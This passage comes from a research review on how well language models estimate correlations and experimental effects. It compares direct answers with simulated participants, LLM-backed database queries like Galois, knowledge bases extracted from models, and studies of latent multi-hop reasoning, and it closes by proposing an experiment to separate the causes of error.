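| Always $200 | about 4,060 | $64 |
| GPT-4 with no equation | 8,628 | $93 |

The 128 measures how well the copies ran the scene. If they had all followed the rules perfectly, it would be close to zero.

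The 725 reflects the accuracy lost by summarising the auctions in one linear equation. The equation adds 31 cents to the price for every dollar in the third bidder's budget, even when that bidder is already the richest and the extra money shouldn't matter. The fault is in the equation, not the simulated data. When Manning and colleagues used the second-highest budget as the only cause, the fitted equation explained 97.7% of the variation in price.

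GPT-4 had the same equation as the software, so the increase from 725 to 1,505 comes from how GPT-4 used the equation. It may have made arithmetic mistakes. Manning and colleagues also suggest that it may have ignored some of the information or that other ideas about auctions may have influenced its answer.

The largest drop in error, from 8,628 to 1,505, comes from showing GPT-4 a summary of the simulations. But always answering $200 also cuts the error by more than half, without any simulation. GPT-4's unaided predictions were so poor that almost any sensible reference point would have helped.

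The result also doesn't show that GPT-4 needed the simulation to get the prices right. Anyone who knows the second-price rule can quickly apply it to three budgets and get an error of 128. GPT-4 may well have been able to state the rule, since it is in textbooks, but Manning and colleagues didn't report asking for it. A fairer direct question would have let the model write down the rule and list the three budgets in order before giving a price.

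### Predicting its own copies

In the mug, bail and job scenes, the correct answer is defined as whatever the copies of GPT-4 did. The simulated judges added $522 to the bail for each previous conviction, on an average bail of about $54,000. GPT-4 guessed $5,000, which may have been closer to what real judges do. Manning and colleagues didn't compare either figure with real bail decisions, so these scenes test only whether a model can predict what its own copies will do.

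*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of self-prediction with a trust game. One player gets $10 and decides how much to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The researchers asked three open models how much people of different ages, political views or personalities would send. The same models then played 50 characters with those traits.

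The researchers ranked each trait's levels twice, by how much the model had predicted its characters would send and by how much they sent. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 for Google's Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for the larger of two Llama models and zero for the smaller one. These figures are rough, because many traits have only a few levels. Citizenship has two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1, and for the smaller Llama it switched from one to the other when the question changed.

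The models often got the sizes of the effects wrong even when they got the order right. For the personality trait openness to experience, all three models ranked the levels exactly as their characters later behaved. But the share of the variation in payments explained by openness differed between their predictions and the simulation by 0.54 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's guesses showed the same pattern, with mostly correct signs but wrong sizes. Explaining the rules of the game before asking for predictions didn't make the predictions more consistent with the simulations.

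We can't tell from this kind of mismatch which answer to trust. If a model predicts that older people will send more, but its older characters send less, either answer could be closer to how real people behave.

Even the auction, which has an independent answer, is a poor guide to how people behave, because human bidders don't follow the theory exactly. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compared five models with human bidders in seven laboratory settings. People bid too much in second-price auctions, while most of the models that deviated from the theory bid too little. But when the auction formats were ranked by how far bidders strayed from the theory, the three large models without built-in reasoning gave the same order as people. Newer models won't necessarily be more like people in this respect. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites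 earlier work in which models that reasoned better came closer to the theoretical optimum than to the human results.

### Tests against real people

Simulated participants can predict the results of real experiments quite well. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would in each condition, and calculated each effect as the difference between conditions. In the 2024 version of the study, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85. GPT-4 did about as well as pooled human forecasts.

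Memory doesn't seem to explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. But memory can be a problem for other tests. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) used an experiment that told people how many Americans think the public should try to fight global warming. Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, recognised the experiment in all 20 calls, so a match with the human result could come from recall.

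The simulated effects in the 70 experiments were also systematically too large. This is compatible with a high correlation, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Overestimation is therefore not limited to direct guesses. Smith (2026) similarly found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

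Simulation can also produce effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. Interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, are harder to reproduce than main effects. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant, they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

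Researchers can't easily tell from simulated answers whether the effects calculated from them will be right. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Li found only a weak relationship between how closely three models' simulated answers resembled the human ones and how accurate the resulting effects were. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the effects less accurate.

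Better instructions for the simulated people may help. Manning and Horton's follow-up paper, *General Social Agents* (2025), bases the instructions on theories of behaviour and on human data from a few games. Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025) quotes the main result, which is that in a random sample of 1,500 new games, these agents predicted human play better on average than game theory or agents without such instructions. The comparison didn't include a model that predicted directly how people would play.

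Chen and colleagues (2025) tested direct prediction in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They asked for the conclusions of 276 field experiments, and about 78% of the answers were correct. Simulated participants had done poorly on field experiments in the 2024 version of the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues. These results don't establish that asking directly works better, because the experiments were different and a percentage of correct conclusions isn't comparable to a correlation between effect sizes.

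No study seems to have compared the same model's simulated effects with its directly stated ones on the same set of human experiments. The closest is *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which predicted where people would click first in a user interface. In 96% of the tasks, simulating the participants one by one gave a less accurate distribution of clicks than using a single persona for the whole population, mainly because nearly all the simulated individuals clicked on the same thing. But this result concerns how varied people's choices are, not the effect of a treatment.

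*Prompting for Policy* (2025) tests a simpler version of the idea, in which the model plays a person but still gives a direct forecast. GPT-4o made economic forecasts with and without detailed descriptions of the forecaster it was supposed to be. The typical errors differed by 0.01 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If simulation helps, giving the model a role is probably not enough, and the benefit has to come from running the separate cases and calculating the result.

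## Does the same advantage appear for lists, filters and totals?

Computing a correlation across countries means summing over the rows of a table, as databases routinely do. Database researchers have therefore faced the same choice between asking a language model for an answer and asking it for the rows. Their questions have exact answers, such as a list of cities, so they can count wrong and missing rows separately.

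### What a database query does

A query is a precise request for data from a database, usually written in a language called SQL. To answer it, software fetches a table's rows and filters them, keeping those that meet the query's conditions. If the query needs two tables, the software joins them by matching rows, for example by adding the country's capital to each city's row. It can also group the rows, say by country, and compute a count, total or average for each group.

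*Logical and Physical Optimizations for SQL Query Execution over Large Language Models* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) describes Galois, a system that runs such queries with a language model in place of the stored tables. Galois calls the model only to fetch data. It prompts the model for a table with the columns the query needs, then asks for more rows until the model returns nothing new or ten turns have passed. Ordinary software then joins, groups and adds up the data, and applies any filters that Galois did not put in the prompt.

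### Why adding conditions can spoil the answer

Suppose the query asks for European cities with more than a million people and more than fifteen private hospitals. If the prompt contains neither condition, the model has to list every city in Europe. If it contains both, the list is short, but the model has to check two things about each city. Satriani and colleagues illustrate four versions, with the model's figure for private hospitals in brackets:

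| Conditions in the prompt | Cities the model returns | Cities in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lisbon (16), Paris (9), Madrid (20) | Madrid |
| Both | Rome (3), Madrid (20) | Rome, Madrid |
| Over 15 private hospitals | Zurich (18), Utrecht (10) | None |
| Over a million people | Madrid (20), Paris (9), Berlin (16) | Madrid, Berlin |

With both conditions in the prompt, the model includes Rome even though its own figure for Rome is three hospitals. The software has no conditions left to apply, so Rome stays. With only the hospital condition in the prompt, the model returns two cities that are too small, and the software removes both. Using only the population condition works best because the model is good at listing large cities, and the software can then apply the hospital condition and remove Paris.

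Checking every condition again at the end would remove Rome, but it couldn't add a city that the model never listed. Even the best version here is incomplete, since in a second illustration with the same population condition, the model also returns London, with 34 private hospitals.

Galois decides which of a query's conditions to include in the prompt by asking the model whether its confidence in each one is high or low. If confidence is high for exactly one condition, Galois includes only that one. If confidence is high for several, Galois includes every condition in the query, and if confidence is high for none, Galois includes no conditions. On geography queries with at least two conditions, this rule scored 0.708 out of 1, compared with 0.637 for never including conditions and 0.598 for always including all of them.

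### Whole rows or names first

Galois can request whole rows at once, or request the cities' names first and then make a separate request for each city's other columns. The second method takes more requests, but each one is simple.

A model can get facts wrong in a wide table that it gets right when asked for less. Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *RelationalFactQA*, asked a model for US counties and their states and got nearly perfect results. When they also asked for each county's area, the model returned only 51 of the 3,246 rows, and 40 of those had the wrong area. In one table it gave Maricopa County 8,500 square miles, but when asked about that county alone, it correctly answered 9,224. In another test, GPT-4.1 listed the surnames of Italy's 23 players at the 2016 European football championship perfectly. When the request grew to 53 columns, its score on the same surnames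 fell to 0.516.

Asking for names first has a weakness too, because every later request about a wrong name is wasted. *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* tested this approach on 100 Wikipedia tables with older models. When asked for names first, GPT-4 found 55.8% of the correct row names, up from 40.6%, but the share of its names that were correct fell from 62.5% to 55.6%.

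Galois therefore prompts the model to rate its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can list the names, and raises that rating to the power of the number of columns in the answer. For three columns, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.73 and 0.8 becomes 0.51. With the larger Llama model, Galois prompts for names first if the result is above 0.6. On the geography queries, it chose the better method 75% of the time.

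### How large were the gains?

The evaluation used 92 queries. The model had to answer 77 of them from memory, on subjects such as geography, films and presidents. For the other 15, the prompt included extracts from documents that the model could not have seen in training, about the 2024–25 Premier League season or large companies in 2024.

Each score is the average of three measures: how accurate the individual cells are, how close the number of rows is to the correct number, and what share of the correct rows the model returned with every cell right. Numbers within 10% of the true value count as right. A third of the score therefore depends only on how many rows come back, whatever is in them. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

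| Method | Score, from memory | Correct rows returned, from memory | Score, from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language question | 0.254 | 6.5% | 0.389 |
| SQL query given to the model | 0.481 | 35.1% | 0.520 |
| Software with one request per cell | 0.531 | 38.9% | not tested |
| Galois | 0.622 | 46.4% | 0.711 |

Satriani and colleagues report gains of "up to 144%" over plain-language questions and 29% over giving the model the SQL query. Both figures compare average scores on the 77 memory queries, so despite the "up to", they describe typical gains for this model rather than its best cases.

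The 144% figure overstates the benefit of doing the analysis outside the model. More than half of the improvement came from rewriting the question in SQL, which raised the score from 0.254 to 0.481 while the model still did all the work. The 29% figure is a better estimate, but part of it comes from Galois's rules for fetching data. With one request per cell (as in Zabaleta and Lehman's experiment on countries) and no conditions in the prompt, the score was only 0.05 above the SQL prompt's. The split depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with SQL (0.240) than with plain language (0.258), and scored 0.468 with Galois.

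Galois also did better on the queries about documents, by 83% over plain-language prompts and 37% over SQL prompts. The model was given the relevant extracts, so failure to recall stored facts can't explain why the direct answers were worse. It also had trouble selecting and combining the facts it was given, so some of the advantage of writing the data out first doesn't depend on latent knowledge.

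The advantage disappeared on memory queries with a single numerical condition, where Galois scored 0.517 and giving the model the SQL query scored 0.545. Always picking the best plan for each query would have raised Galois's overall average only from 0.622 to 0.666, so most of the remaining errors must come from the rows the model wrote out.

### Queries with totals

Totals are harder than lists because one missing or wrong row can make the whole answer wrong. Galois's scores fell on queries with totals, groups or joins. *RelationalFactQA* gives figures for 49 questions with totals or similar calculations. It calls its version of the two-step method "chain of thought", but software does the second step. The scores below average the accuracy of the cells and of whole rows:

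| Model | Plain-language question | Model fetches, software calculates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.447 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.366 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.237 | 0.254 |

The first two models did better when they answered directly. This may be because many texts state totals, such as the number of US states, so a model can recall them without counting. The comparison may also be unfair, because the two-step method couldn't join tables. Any question that needed both a join and a total would have counted against that method even if the model knew every row.

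Over all 696 questions in the benchmark, the two-step method raised the average score for eight of the nine models, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. The exception was GPT-4.1, which was also the best at answering plain questions. No model returned more than a quarter of the correct rows with every cell right. The large gains from Galois are therefore a poor guide to what other models or simpler fetching methods would achieve.

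### What happens when rows are missing

Zabaleta and Lehman gave their model the names of the fifty countries, so it couldn't leave any out. A request for "all European cities" comes with no such list. In the earlier example of five invented countries, suppose the model never mentions Estova, which has the highest birth rate and the lowest democracy score. The other eight values are unchanged, but the mean democracy score rises from 6 to 7, and the correlation becomes

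−25 ÷ √(125 × 10) ≈ −0.71

instead of −0.87. Someone who checked every cell in the table would find no mistakes.

Omissions would tend to matter less in a larger table if they were random, but models are more likely to leave out little-known entities, which often differ from famous ones in what a user wants to measure. Satriani and colleagues ran the same 13 queries on the presidents of the United States and of Venezuela. Galois scored 0.862 for the United States and 0.482 for Venezuela. Plain-language questions scored 0.263 and 0.203, too low to show how much less the model knew about Venezuela.

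In the tests on Wikipedia tables, models also did better on pages with more visitors, but *RelationalFactQA* reports that popularity made no difference, perhaps because its questions cover only entities that appear on Wikipedia. Missing names were only part of the problem with the Wikipedia tables. Even when GPT-4 received all the correct row names, its score on the other cells rose only from 12.2% to 23.9%.

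### Writing out everything a model holds

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, had GPT-4o-mini write out its facts without tailoring them to a particular query. They first asked for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, in a three-part form such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". They then asked about MIT and every other named entity in the replies, and continued until they were ten steps from Bush. The result, GPTKB, contains 101 million facts about 2.9 million entities and cost $3,500. Anyone can run ordinary database queries on it.

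Of 1,000 facts checked against web search results, 31% were confirmed, 61% were judged plausible and 7% were judged false. The total number of rivers would be too high, because the Elbe appears under five names. Only 6,000 of the 61,000 facts that name a company's parent also appear in the parent's list of subsidiaries, so the number of subsidiaries depends on which entries one counts. The number of facts about a person also varies when the same request is repeated. Of 100 replies about Bush, 52 contained about 21 facts each and 32 contained about 38.

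Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined a later version built from GPT-4.1 in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* and found about 75% of its facts accurate. They also compared it with ChatGPT's direct answers, which were that it probably knew more men than women, and more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones. In the written-out facts, "female" appeared 1.16 times as often as "male", and Canadian entities outnumbered Chinese ones by 3.29 to 1. They concluded that both direct answers were false.

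For men and women, this conclusion is doubtful because only about 22% of the people in the data have a stated gender. In the 2024 version, there are nearly two women for every man among those with a stated gender, but judging by first names, there appear to be more men than women overall. The model may mention gender more often for women. For Chinese entities, the result could be partly due to all the prompts being in English. In both cases, the count depends on what the model wrote down, so it can't prove that the direct answer was wrong.

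The newest version, described in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), is smaller but appears much more accurate. It has 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities, and human checkers judged 94.5% of 200 sampled facts to be true. Part of the improvement over the 31% in 2024 may come from different checking, since the earlier test counted a fact as true only if a few search results confirmed it. The new version also uses context to distinguish the city of Munich from the film *Munich*, and to recognise "The Big Apple" as New York, which makes counts more reliable. But checking a sample of the facts in the database doesn't show which entities are missing, so a count could still be badly wrong even if every fact were true.

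## Why might a model know the facts and not the relationship?

Zabaleta and Lehman got usable answers when they asked a model for the values used to calculate a correlation, but poor ones when they asked for the correlation itself. The calculation may take more steps than the model can do in an immediate reply. The model may be unable to use a stored fact until it has written the fact down. Its training text may have included the values many times but never the relationship. Or the model may have learned roughly what the relationship is but still give the wrong number for it. More than one of these explanations may be true, but each suggests a different remedy.

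### Ten operations per country

To work out the correlation for the five invented countries, a model has to recall ten values and then do 50 pieces of arithmetic. For fifty countries it needs 100 values and 500 pieces of arithmetic:

| Step | 5 countries | 50 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Find the two means | 10 | 100 |
| Subtract the means from the values | 10 | 100 |
| Multiply and square the distances | 15 | 150 |
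| Add up the products and the two sets of squares | 12 | 147 |
| Multiply the sums of squares, take the root, divide | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 500 |

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen or more. If the next token is the start of "−0.5", the model has to finish the whole calculation in that pass. Writing before it answers gives the model more passes, each of which can use the text written so far.

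Five hundred operations may fit in one pass because a layer can do many at once. All hundred subtractions can happen together, and adding fifty numbers takes only six rounds if the model adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. The longest chain of operations that must happen in sequence is 12 steps for five countries and 18 for fifty, so the number of layers alone doesn't rule out a correct immediate answer. The harder part is probably looking up a hundred values at once and keeping track of which country each one belongs to.

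The model doesn't need an exact answer either. Suppose it used only five of the fifty countries, picked at random, and got their values right. Its correlation would be off by about 0.42 on average if the two variables were unrelated, and by less if they were related. Zabaleta and Lehman's direct estimates for countries were off by 0.483. So the length of the calculation explains those errors only if the model couldn't handle even five countries.

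A model may know the facts and not the relationship because models struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, even when they don't have to recall any. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) switched off written reasoning in 15 open models and gave them a list of the links between 50 to 60 labelled points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but they counted its neighbours correctly only 43–69% of the time, although points had an average of three neighbours.

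Relationships seem to be harder for models to estimate than single variables. In *Beyond Facts* (2026), models read YouTube comments about films and music released after their training data ended. They were generally better at estimating how common an opinion or topic was overall than how two features of the comments were related.

### Facts that a model must write down first

Nobody outside the company that trained an ordinary language model knows exactly what is in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The basic model had 12 layers and 124 million weights.

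The researchers then trained the model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, it answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, even though it had memorised the text. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences in random order, it answered 96.6% correctly. A model can therefore be able to recite a fact but unable to use it to answer a question.

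In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that recalled birth dates almost perfectly and majors 98% of the time. They trained it on questions that go one small step beyond recall. Some were about birth months. Others were about how "lucky" a person's major was, using an arbitrary score from 0 to 99 for each of 100 majors. One version of the model learned to answer at once, and another learned to write down the relevant facts first, such as "October; September". These are the results on new people after training on 50,000 others:

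| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is this person's major luckier than that one's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how many points is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The question about points is the closest to a relational question, since it needs two stored values and a subtraction. Immediate answers were no better than guesses. The result for even months is better than suggested by the paper's statement that models fail at this task without writing out the month. Still, the model needed 50,000 examples to learn a rule about twelve months, and with 10,000 it reached only 75.9%.

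Practice at writing facts down didn't carry over to immediate answers. A model that had written the facts down in half of its training examples scored 55.0% when it had to say at once which major was luckier. In a larger version of the experiment, immediate comparisons of majors were still barely better than guessing after 2.5 million training examples.

The model can probably do the arithmetic. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was even without writing down the sum, as long as the numbers were in the question. It did much worse when it had to recall the numbers. When asked to compare the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1950, it was right 71.1% of the time, and only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Yet it could state the individual birth dates with 99% accuracy. In the paper's examples, it answered correctly after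 writing out the facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested reverse search, in which the question gives a person's details and asks for the name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question gave all six details and asked only for the first name. It improved only when the training biographies put some of the details before the name. GPT-4 had the same weakness. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%.

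A correlation doesn't require reverse search if the prompt lists the countries, because the model can go from each name to its values. But a database filter such as "countries with a democracy score above 8" may require the model to go from a value to the names, which could be one reason why rows go missing.

Real facts may be easier to combine than the facts in these biographies. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing anything out first, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Kenya appears in many contexts in a model's training data, so its birth rate may be easier to use than an invented person's major.

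### How many stored facts can current models combine?

Detkov and colleagues also tested questions about real facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which requires two facts. They counted a question only if the model could answer each of its steps separately. Without writing out their reasoning, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37–64% of the two-fact questions and at most 12% of those requiring four or more facts.

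The same models did far better when the prompt included the facts. It used invented names for all the people and things, so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in 16 similar chains of facts as decoys. The models answered all of the two-fact questions correctly and at least 94% of the three-fact ones. The chain is equally long in both tests, so the number of steps can't explain the difference by itself, and recalling the facts seems to use up additional capacity.

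For questions with six facts, accuracy was 2–6% from memory. When the facts were written in the prompt, it was 4–29% with invented names and 36–71% with real names. Written facts therefore helped most when the model could also draw on its memory of them, as it can after filling in a table of real countries.

How well a model combines two facts also depends on the type of fact that links them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, tested models on questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It left out questions whose starting point (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the linking fact was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Birth rates and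 democracy scores are numbers, like years, so a correlation between them may depend on a kind of fact that models combine poorly.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies of models' internals that found a model often retrieves the middle fact, such as the director's name, correctly, but its later layers don't use it. One plausible reason is that by the time the model has the name, it has already passed the layers that would supply the birth year. Writing the name down would solve this, because the name then goes through all the layers again.

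If so, a model that sends its numbers through the same layers more than once should depend less on writing. An informal test from September 2026 fits this idea. Subramani gave 24 questions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with at least 20 attempts each, and told them to answer without reasoning. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers. Several questions ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a certain city's airport bears, and the questions differ in how they identify the city:

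| How the question identifies the city | Steps | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river through Ulm" for the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and Sol's at two or three, and suspects that the difference comes from Astra's "looped" design, which reuses layers. Looping would give a model several chances to look up stored facts. But Raschka, who also wrote about looped models in September 2026, described what people knew about Astra's design as rumours.

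Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that larger models would not easily overcome these limits. Astra's results are evidence against that for short chains of facts, but they are much weaker evidence about correlations. A chain of five facts can be followed one fact at a time, while a correlation over fifty countries requires a hundred values at once. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any current model, including Astra, can compute a correlation from stored values without writing them down.

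### What the training text contains

The training text may give every country's birth rate but never the correlation across the fifty countries, so a model that mostly repeats that text would have to guess the correlation.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. It tested models' knowledge of the distributions that describe real populations, found it poor overall, and concluded that models don't seem to absorb real-world statistics naturally. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites another finding that supports it. Models can learn to combine a chain of facts without writing them out, but the training data they need grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

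However, training can combine scattered facts into something that no single document states. In one experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 further training on distances between known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it, so no single distance gave the location away. The place was Paris, but this was not in the training data. The paper did the same for four other cities, with about 5,000 distances each. Afterwards the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning and with no distances in the prompt.

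There were four other tasks:

| Task | What the model saw in training | What it had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but clearly affected by the real bias |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | The rule, such as *x* + 14 | Stated most simple rules, struggled with more complex linear ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but above the baseline |
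| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

The coin task is the closest to a correlation, because the answer summarizes many separate cases. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The models rarely stated the bias accurately, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to identify which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

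The models probably worked out these summaries during training, rather than recalling the examples when asked. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse than after training on them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. Later work cited in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can also describe a behaviour that their training examples only demonstrate.

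A model may be able to state a relationship it has never read, if learning the relationship helped it predict its training text. A model that has learned that birth rates tend to fall as democracy rises can make a better guess about a country it knows little about. For a well-documented country, it can memorise both values. The model might therefore learn a rough tendency for countries in general, but not an accurate figure for the relationship in any particular set of fifty.

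It is also unclear how much of this happens in ordinary training. The models in *Connecting the Dots* saw thousands of examples of one kind in a fixed format, whereas ordinary text is more varied and full of irrelevant material. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, but add that the variety might help.

Gong and Castro Fernandez tested GPT-4o, a model trained in the ordinary way. Their test was designed to separate correlations it remembered from ones it inferred from the context, and they concluded that its estimates also worked for correlations it had not seen in training. If they are right, a model can give a useful direct estimate of a relationship that its training text never stated, although a precise estimate may be less likely.

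### The right direction and the wrong size

GPT-4's guesses about simulated experiments mostly had the right sign, but a typical guess was about twice the correct size. A model may similarly have learned that birth rates and democracy have a fairly strong negative correlation, but not whether that correlation is −0.4 or −0.7.

The results from Gong and Castro Fernandez allow a rough check. Their test set had equal numbers of correlations at every strength from −1 to 1. Someone who knew every sign but nothing about the sizes could always answer 0.5 or −0.5, and would miss by 0.25 on average. GPT-4o missed by 0.26, but it also had the wrong sign in 21.2% of cases. Someone who made that many sign errors and answered only 0.5 or −0.5 would miss by at least 0.30 on average, even if all the wrong signs fell on the weakest correlations.

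GPT-4o missed by 0.26, slightly less than 0.30, so it must have known something about size. It may not have known much, because this improvement of 0.04 is small compared with the 0.21 gained from knowing the signs, which lowers the error from 0.51 to 0.30. But 0.30 is the lowest possible error for someone who knows no sizes, so GPT-4o's real advantage could be larger. We also can't tell from this comparison whether its estimates were usually too large or too small.

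A regression coefficient makes the problem worse because it depends on the units. In the five-country table, one more birth per 1,000 people goes with a democracy score 0.3 points lower. If the table gave births per 100 people, the coefficient would be −3, while the correlation would still be −0.87. A model asked for a coefficient therefore needs both the strength of the relationship and the spread of each variable. This may be partly why GPT-4 guessed an impossible effect of height on getting a job.

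However, poor use of numbers couldn't explain large errors on a feature such as feathers, because a model doesn't need to distinguish between similar values to give a correlation of 1 between having feathers and being a bird. Zabaleta and Lehman don't report the errors for single features, so readers can't check whether GPT-4o-mini made large errors on features like this.

### Models that reason at length or run code

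In principle, a model that lists the hundred values and then works through the sums or runs code on them avoids both the limit on calculation and the need to use facts it hasn't written. The training text and the number scale would then hardly matter, because the model would be calculating the relationship instead of guessing it.

As of December 2026, no published test seems to compare immediate answers, written reasoning and code on the same correlations. The closest is a test of averages for narrowly defined groups. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for 178 figures, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They chose the conditions at random so the answers were unlikely to appear in any training text. Three of the six models were specially trained to reason in writing.

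For most models, the average error was at least as large as that of an estimate based on five real cases from the group. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, came closer than a five-case estimate for 74% of the health figures, 51% of the company finance figures and 37% of the salary figures. Apart from a clearly weaker Llama model, the models differed little in accuracy, so training in reasoning didn't help much.

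Renda and colleagues' result doesn't count much against reasoning about countries, though. With fifty named countries, a model can recall each one and rebuild the table of data. It can't do that for an average weight, because the people behind the average are anonymous and no model can recall them one by one. Reasoning can still adjust a known national average up or down.

There is better evidence on how written reasoning helps a model recall single facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written in its reasoning, removed those that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Meaningless filler text helped less, and on one set of questions its benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens. These findings fit Allen-Zhu and Li's results better than they fit the explanation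 that the model simply lacks enough computing steps.

Models can also learn to make better use of writing. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that rewarding an open OpenAI model for correct trivia answers raised its recall by 9.9 percentage points on questions of the same kind, but by only 2.1 points on questions that require several facts. Similar training might teach a model to list the cases before it states a correlation, but nobody seems to have tried it.

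### An experiment to separate the causes

A suitable experiment could start with invented countries, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with people. Researchers would create perhaps 40 groups of 50 countries, with two variables for each country and a different correlation in each group, from −0.9 to 0.9. They would train a model on the values in many different wordings, with the two variables in separate documents. For half of the groups, other documents would also state the correlation. Once the model could recall nearly all of the values, they would ask for each group's correlation in several ways, always with the countries' names in the prompt:

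| Version of the question | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | None, this is the baseline |
| Immediate answer after filler text as long as the table | Too few computing steps |
| Immediate answer with the model's own 100 values in the prompt | Facts that the model must write first |
| The same values, with written reasoning or code allowed | Arithmetic too long for an immediate answer |
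| Which of two groups has the stronger correlation? | Poor use of the number scale |

If the baseline is accurate only for groups whose correlation appeared in the training documents, the training text is the main cause. If putting the values in the prompt makes immediate answers accurate, the model has trouble using facts it hasn't written. If the answers become accurate only once the model can also write out the sums or run code, it has trouble with the arithmetic. If the model ranks the groups correctly but gives the wrong numbers, it has a problem with the scale. Researchers could confirm this by plotting its answers against the real correlations. The points would lie close to a line or curve, but not the line where answer and correlation are equal.

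Invented facts seem harder to combine than real ones, so the researchers should repeat the test with real countries, even though they can't control what the model has read about them. In both versions, they should compare each answer with the correlation in the cells the model filled in. Otherwise, errors in the cells would make an answer look wrong even if the model had correctly combined everything it knew.

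## How do errors in the generated values change the estimated relationship?

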